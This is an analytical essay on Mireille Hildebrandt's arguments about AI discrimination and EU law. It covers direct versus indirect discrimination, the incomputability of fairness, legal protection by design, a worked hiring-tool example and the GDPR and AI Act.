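*Discriminatory AI and the Law* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2022) sets out European law's separate tests for direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is generally harder to justify. Both tests apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

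In *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*, Hildebrandt describes direct discrimination as a deliberate attempt to exclude people, out of intended disrespect or a marked lack of concern, and indirect discrimination as exclusion without intent. Under EU law, however, direct discrimination does not require a wish to harm or insult anyone. Economists distinguish discrimination that comes from dislike from "statistical" discrimination, as when an employer who knows little about two applicants hires the younger because young people are more productive on average. The employer may have nothing against older people but has still treated the older applicant worse because of age. Insurers likewise did not have to dislike men to charge them more.

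Hildebrandt's other definition of direct discrimination is the use of a variable that stands for a protected ground. This definition is closer to EU law and much more useful for machine learning, since a model has no intentions.

Hildebrandt also wrongly treats a rule about pregnancy as at most indirect sex discrimination, reasoning that pregnancy is not a prohibited ground. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused for that reason.

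### From neighbourhood to ethnic origin

Both tests can apply to Hildebrandt's life insurer, which charges more in low-income neighbourhoods. The insurer would discriminate directly if it charged people of colour more because of their colour, wherever they lived. If it looks only at the address, its rule is neutral on its face but may still discriminate indirectly if people of colour are more likely to live in those neighbourhoods.

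Suppose 120 of the insurer's 200 customers of colour live in low-income neighbourhoods, as do 160 of its 800 white customers. The higher premium then falls on 60% of the customers of colour and 20% of the white customers, and the insurer would have to justify the difference. Pricing risk is a legitimate aim, and using the address is an appropriate means if it helps to predict how long people live. The insurer would find it harder to show that using the address is necessary. If questions about smoking and medical history predicted this as well and did less harm to customers of colour, the insurer would probably lose.

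Somebody also has to discover the disadvantage. Hildebrandt points out that doing so requires data on customers' ethnic origin, which the insurer may not have and may even be legally forbidden to collect.

### The Motherhood Plan case

A British case that Hildebrandt cites shows how much can depend on justification. In April 2020 the government introduced grants for self-employed people whose businesses had suffered in the pandemic. *Self-Employment Support Scheme appeal dismissed* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2022) explains that officials based the grants on average trading profits over the three tax years from 2016 to 2019. Suppose a woman normally makes £30,000 a year, but made only £7,500 in each of two of those years because she spent 39 weeks of each on maternity leave. Her average is £15,000, so she gets half as much as a man who made £30,000 in all three years.

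The claimants were the Motherhood Plan, a charity, and an energy analyst who had taken 39 weeks of leave after each of two births. Hildebrandt suggests the scheme could be called direct discrimination, because it treated women whose profits had fallen through pregnancy like anyone else with the same profits. But the claimants argued that it was unjustified indirect discrimination, according to 11KBW's *Court of Appeal dismisses discrimination challenge to the Self-Employed Income Support Scheme*. They relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from EU law.

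They lost in the High Court in February 2021, in the ruling that Hildebrandt cites, and again in the Court of Appeal that November. The appeal judges accepted that the government might have found a way to assess recent mothers separately with more time. But it needed a scheme that was fast, simple and easy to verify, and they concluded that it was "justified in introducing the scheme" without special provision for these mothers (rightsnet, 2021). The case is therefore a poor example of direct discrimination, but it shows that a court can allow a disadvantage that many people would call unfair.

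### Whether deep learning erases the distinction

The grant formula was public, so anyone could work out how maternity leave reduced the payment. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, makes such effects much harder to work out. In the essay, Hildebrandt predicts that deep learning will make the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination "an illusion".

Hildebrandt starts by examining the distinction's underlying assumption that one can tell a variable that stands for a protected ground from one that merely correlates with it. A deep network combines a huge number of variables in ways that are hard to follow. An insurer may leave out ethnic origin, yet some mixture of postcode, first name and shopping habits may track it almost perfectly. It is then unclear whether the network has used ethnic origin or only things that correlate with it. The insurer will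 say that its model is accurate and cannot be biased, because the data did not include anyone's ethnic origin. Hildebrandt answers that leaving out the variable hides bias without preventing it, and that the insurer has confused the ban on direct discrimination with the ban on indirect discrimination.

Von Ungern-Sternberg expects the distinction to survive. She thinks developers can easily avoid direct discrimination by keeping protected characteristics out of their algorithms, which will make indirect discrimination more important. Xenidis and Senden describe a hypothetical promotion model that is not given applicants' sex but rewards long working hours. It would disadvantage women, who work fewer hours on average because they do more of the caring at home. An ordinary claim of indirect discrimination fits this case well. It is less clear that leaving out a protected characteristic avoids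 direct discrimination when a network can in effect reconstruct it.

The Court of Justice had already faced a similar problem in a case that did not involve machine learning. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at a normal height elsewhere. The practice depended only on the district, but the court held that it could still be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people who lived there. Otherwise, it might be indirect discrimination.

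With a deep network, there may be no such reason to find. If developers pick inputs because they reveal ethnic origin, a court can apply *CHEZ*. If training combines inputs in a way that reveals ethnic origin and nobody notices, it is much less clear what the court should look for. Hildebrandt is right that this will cause trouble, but "illusion" is too strong, because whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect still affects which defences are available. An insurer accused of indirect discrimination can cite its model's accuracy as part of a justification, while one accused of direct discrimination usually cannot.

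Deep learning also hinders claims of indirect discrimination less than claims of direct discrimination. To show that 60% of customers of colour and 20% of white customers pay a premium, a claimant needs to know who pays it, but not how the network calculated the price.

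## What fairness requires from law

The chapter treats law as a separate standard for judging a machine learning system. Hildebrandt (2020) cites the chapter in *Code-Driven Law* for the modest point that people should acknowledge the limits of computation and its "framing problem" instead of rejecting computation. In that essay, her textbook and two articles, she works out what the law should demand of developers.

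### Why she thinks fairness is not computable

Hildebrandt writes in *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason* that "fairness is not computable". Her claim allows for computers calculating something called fairness. Her finance slides say that people can make what matters computable in different ways, and that the differences matter. Her claim is unlike Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve certain precisely defined problems, because fairness has no agreed definition.

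Suppose two people with the same degree and experience apply for a job, but one has just taken two years off to raise a child. Equal treatment means treating like cases alike, so someone first has to decide whether the two years make these cases different. The gap may matter for a surgeon, who has to stay in practice, but not for a receptionist. Hildebrandt calls the ability to see which differences matter "discernment" and links it to Aristotle's practical reason, the trained judgment of an experienced practitioner. More data about the applicants would not settle the question, because the data do not include reasons why a difference should count.

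A fair decision also has to fit cases that have not arisen yet, since people plan their lives around how they expect others to treat them. A model learns from old cases, and Hildebrandt points out in *Code-Driven Law* that its predictions can change new ones. If applicants find out that a hiring model favours CVs containing the word "leadership", they will add it to theirs, and the word will no longer help the employer choose between them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

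Hildebrandt's third argument concerns legal language. In the textbook, she imagines a contract that requires an employee to drive a truck from A to B within a reasonable time. To have software enforce the contract, a programmer must decide in advance what counts as reasonable, perhaps six hours with a list of exceptions. One day the driver will meet a closed bridge that is not on the list, which a court could take into account. Words like "fair" leave even more room for dispute. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, calls fairness, justice and equality "essentially contested concepts", because people who agree about them in the abstract may still disagree about how to apply them.

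The third argument is more dated than the others. Hildebrandt was writing about code with fixed rules, and a language model can now apply the word "reasonable" to a bridge that no programmer thought of. Courts also have to settle on one reading of a word to decide a case, but it matters to Hildebrandt that the losing side can dispute that reading before an independent judge. This contestability requires somebody who has a duty to listen to the driver and the power to overturn the result, which a better model does not provide.

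### What governments and private parties owe

Hildebrandt's distinction between distributive and corrective justice helps show who should answer for an unfair result. In her view, distributive justice requires governments to show all their citizens equal respect and concern, which citizens don't owe one another. A mother may care more about her own child than about a stranger's, but an official who moved her child's application to the top of the pile would be corrupt. Corrective justice between private parties depends on their relationship. Strangers usually settle their exchanges immediately and in money, while employers and employees depend on each other for years and exchange much that is hard to price.

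Hildebrandt's childcare example shows why good behaviour by private parties may not be enough. People of colour may have less access to childcare because it costs too much, is too far away or has no staff who speak their language. Parents without childcare struggle to take a job. The nurseries can reply that they have to make a living, are free to choose where to open, and can't be forced to hire only people who speak a particular language. Even if all of this is true, the parents are still shut out of work. Hildebrandt then asks whether the government has a duty to reorganise the market or offer childcare itself. An audit of an employer's hiring software would miss the problem, because many of these parents never apply.

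Hildebrandt follows the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that law must do justice, give people certainty, and serve the goals that legislatures set. These aims often conflict, as when a fair ruling is impossible to foresee. Judges have to consider all three without a formula for ranking them.

### A mirror for past decisions

Hildebrandt still sees a use for formal measures of fairness. In *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason* she compares them to a mirror that shows people how they have been making decisions. For example, a company could analyse five years of applications and find that its managers interviewed 30% of the men and 18% of equally qualified women. The managers would then have to account for the difference. Hildebrandt wants AI systems to be used to confront people with past and possible future discrimination, not to make or support decisions.

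Hildebrandt is less strict in her textbook, published a year earlier. She accepts software that supports a court's decision, as long as it challenges the judge's thinking instead of replacing it. She worries that judges who no longer weigh the evidence themselves, face to face with the defendant, will lose the skill and come to rely on calculations they cannot assess. She prefers to speak of designing against unfairness, because she finds it a bit pretentious to claim that anyone can design fairness.

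The textbook's version is easier to defend. If software warns a manager that she is about to reject her fourth well-qualified woman in a row, it confronts her with possible discrimination, but it also supports her decision-making. It would be odd to allow the warning only if it had no effect on what she does next.

### Why she prefers law to voluntary ethics

Hildebrandt doubts that enough companies will take such precautions without a legal duty, because careful design costs money and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't. If the law imposes the same minimum on both, she writes, companies can "afford" to act ethically. Voluntary protection also depends on whether the system's builders want to provide it, and the people the system affects cannot insist on it.

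Software can also leave people less room for ethical choice than law does. People can disobey a law and argue about it in court. But if an advertising algorithm learns to show well-paid jobs mainly to white men because this brings in more money, a website owner who carries the advertisements and objects may still find it difficult or impossible to stop.

Hildebrandt proposes *legal protection by design*: building safeguards into computing systems because the law requires them. Elected legislators must help decide what the safeguards cover, and the people subject to them must be able to contest them in court. She contrasts this with "legal by design", software that is supposed to guarantee compliance with a rule, like the truck contract. In *Code-Driven Law*, she lists the minimum for automated decisions: a right to appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, a legal justification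 from whoever uses the system, and access to an independent court.

### A hiring system from purpose to liability

Amazon once built a program to screen job applicants' résumés. According to *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020), the company trained it on ten years of résumés, and the program developed a bias against women. Amazon has since abandoned it. Suppose a retailer wants a similar tool for its call centre and follows Hildebrandt's standards.

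The developers first write down what the tool is for. "Finding the best people" is too vague to test, so they decide to predict which applicants will still be in the job after a year. In the 2019 article on the incomputable self, Hildebrandt argues that good research and data protection law support each other here. A model needs a defined task to learn, and European law requires a specified purpose for using personal data. Stating the purpose also makes it easier to criticise. A critic could point out that some people leave call centres because of bad managers or long commutes, which have little to do with their suitability.

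The developers then record their design choices and the reasons for them. In her slides on software, Hildebrandt (2023) asks who defines a label, who applies it and how it relates to the real world. The retailer's label is "stayed a year". If the developers count a woman whose temporary contract ended during her maternity leave as having left, the model may learn to select against women of childbearing age. Hildebrandt says in her slides on explaining machines that she wants to detect early design decisions that make a difference later, and how to label this woman is such a decision.

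Hildebrandt adopts a standard under which developers publish a plan for the final test before they run it. The standard comes from Hofman, Sharma and Watts, who distinguish exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. They want researchers doing confirmatory work to register in advance how they will prepare the data, which model they will use and how they will measure success. Without a registered plan, developers could test twenty independent versions of a worthless model and report only one that passes. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team could also calculate twenty measures of fairness and report only the one on which the model does best. Hildebrandt expects that companies selling marketing software will not be keen to register their plans, which is a reason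 to make registration compulsory.

Once the tool is in use, the people it rejects must be able to contest the result. The retailer may tell an applicant that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score. This explains the rejection, but to justify it, the retailer would have to show why the gap matters for answering telephones and why the law allows the retailer to consider it. Hildebrandt rightly insists on distinguishing explanation from justification, since a perfectly transparent system can still apply an unlawful rule.

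If the rejection was unlawful, somebody also has to compensate the applicant. The retailer may say that nobody could have foreseen what the model would learn. In the textbook, Hildebrandt discusses removing this defence by relaxing the need to prove intent or negligence when someone uses an unpredictable system. EU law had already relaxed this requirement to some extent for discrimination. In *Dekker*, the case about the pregnant applicant, the Court of Justice also held that the victim need not prove the employer was at fault.

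### Agonistic machine learning

The retailer has built only one model of its applicants. Hildebrandt wants developers to set rival ways of modelling the same people against each other. She calls this *agonistic* machine learning, from the Greek word for a contest, as opposed to "agnostic" machine learning.

In the 2019 article, Hildebrandt bases the idea on a theory of identity. People learn who they are partly from how others address them, but they can resist other people's descriptions, and they act differently in different company. Software can likewise turn one person's behaviour into several different profiles. If every employer and bank relies on the same profile, that person has less freedom to become anything else. Hildebrandt therefore wants the people a system will affect to help design it, and to learn enough about machine learning to argue with the developers.

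Suppose the retailer builds a second model, which predicts how customers will rate each applicant. Each model shortlists 20 of the same 100 people, and 11 names are on both lists. The other nine names on each list differ, so for 18 people an interview depends on which model the retailer uses, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

The comparison does not show which model is fairer, and both may share a flaw. For instance, customers may give lower ratings to people with foreign accents, and the same hostility may drive those people to leave within a year. If the retailer chooses the rival models, it could also pick two that it knows will agree.

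### What the GDPR and the AI Act require

Several of Hildebrandt's demands are already part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018. Organisations must process personal data fairly and for specified purposes. They must also build safeguards into their systems and assess high risks to people's rights beforehand. Hildebrandt points out that this assessment covers rights other than privacy, and includes people whose data the organisation does not hold. She concludes that developers already have a duty to counter discrimination by design. But she accepts that this duty covers only unlawful unfairness, so it may not help people whom the retailer rates lower because they live in a poor neighbourhood.

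The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect someone, for example by denying her a job. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Hildebrandt quotes guidance from European regulators that companies cannot avoid these rules by "fabricating human involvement". The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency whose score had led to the refusal of a loan. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants and sells the scores.

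In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method is to explain how different data would have changed the result. The call-centre applicant could then learn that she would have got an interview without the gap in her employment, but not why the gap should count. The ruling therefore gives her an explanation but not the justification that Hildebrandt also wants.

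The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most recruitment software as high-risk. The companies that develop it must examine their data for biases that may lead to prohibited discrimination. They must also test the software against measures and thresholds defined in advance. This resembles Hofman and colleagues' proposal, except that nobody has to publish the plan. Developers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which eases the problem of missing data that the life insurer faced. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights falls mainly on public bodies, providers of public services, and some banks and insurers, so it would not normally cover the retailer.

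The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. On that timetable, someone the retailer's tool rejects in December 2026 would have to rely on the GDPR and equality law. The proposal did not change the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025 with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

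### Biased managers, measurable tests and systemic harm

Managers are biased too, and their decisions, unlike a model's, can't be rerun with a different name on the application. Hildebrandt accepts that people judge individuals by averages every day. She cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that the COMPAS software predicted reoffending no better than randomly chosen people who knew seven facts about each defendant. Hildebrandt infers that such software may not be worth buying. But even if the software is only as accurate as people, it has the advantage that outsiders can test it.

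But software's scale is a disadvantage. A prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to her, while a tool used by fifty companies may shut the same person out of all fifty. Which does more harm depends on the manager and the tool. The mirror proposal makes good use of software's advantage, but a ban on decision support would go too far because it would also exclude tools that had proved fairer than the managers.

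Judges also need something to measure, even if fairness is not computable. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examine which fairness metrics fit EU equality law. Suppose a company's managers hired 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 equally qualified women. A model that copies their decisions perfectly recommends men twice as often as women, yet it passes any test that compares error rates, because errors are measured against the managers' decisions. Wachter and colleagues call such tests "bias preserving". "Bias transforming" tests, such as comparing the shares of men and women selected, do not use those decisions as the standard.

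Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means improving the actual position of disadvantaged groups and not just applying the same rules to everyone. They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics, and say that companies that choose bias-preserving ones may have to justify the results. This is compatible with Hildebrandt's view as long as the metric serves as evidence. A gap in selection rates gives a court a reason to demand a justification, but the company may have a good one. Employers also cannot simply force the rates to match. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented.

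A right to contest decisions does little good if nobody uses it. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the tool treated other people, and she may not think an interview is worth a lawsuit. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the digital rights network EDRi, Balayn and Gürses (2021) question whether removing bias from AI can solve structural inequality, and criticise EU policy for treating discrimination as a technical problem. Hildebrandt shares some of this concern. In the textbook she repeats Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum's warning that work on fixing a system's bias can distract people from asking whether to use the system at all. Some of her safeguards take effect before anyone sues, since companies have to assess the risks in advance. But the companies carry out these assessments themselves and have an interest in finding that the risks are small.

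Narayanan doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people. If he is right, a company can meet a fairness metric without making anyone's life more just. The finance slides suggest how this can happen. Hildebrandt describes fairness as a proxy for justice, equal outcomes as a way to compare people's shares, and income as an outcome that is easy to count. Each substitution leaves something out. For example, the retailer could interview men and women at equal rates and still pay too little for a parent to afford childcare.
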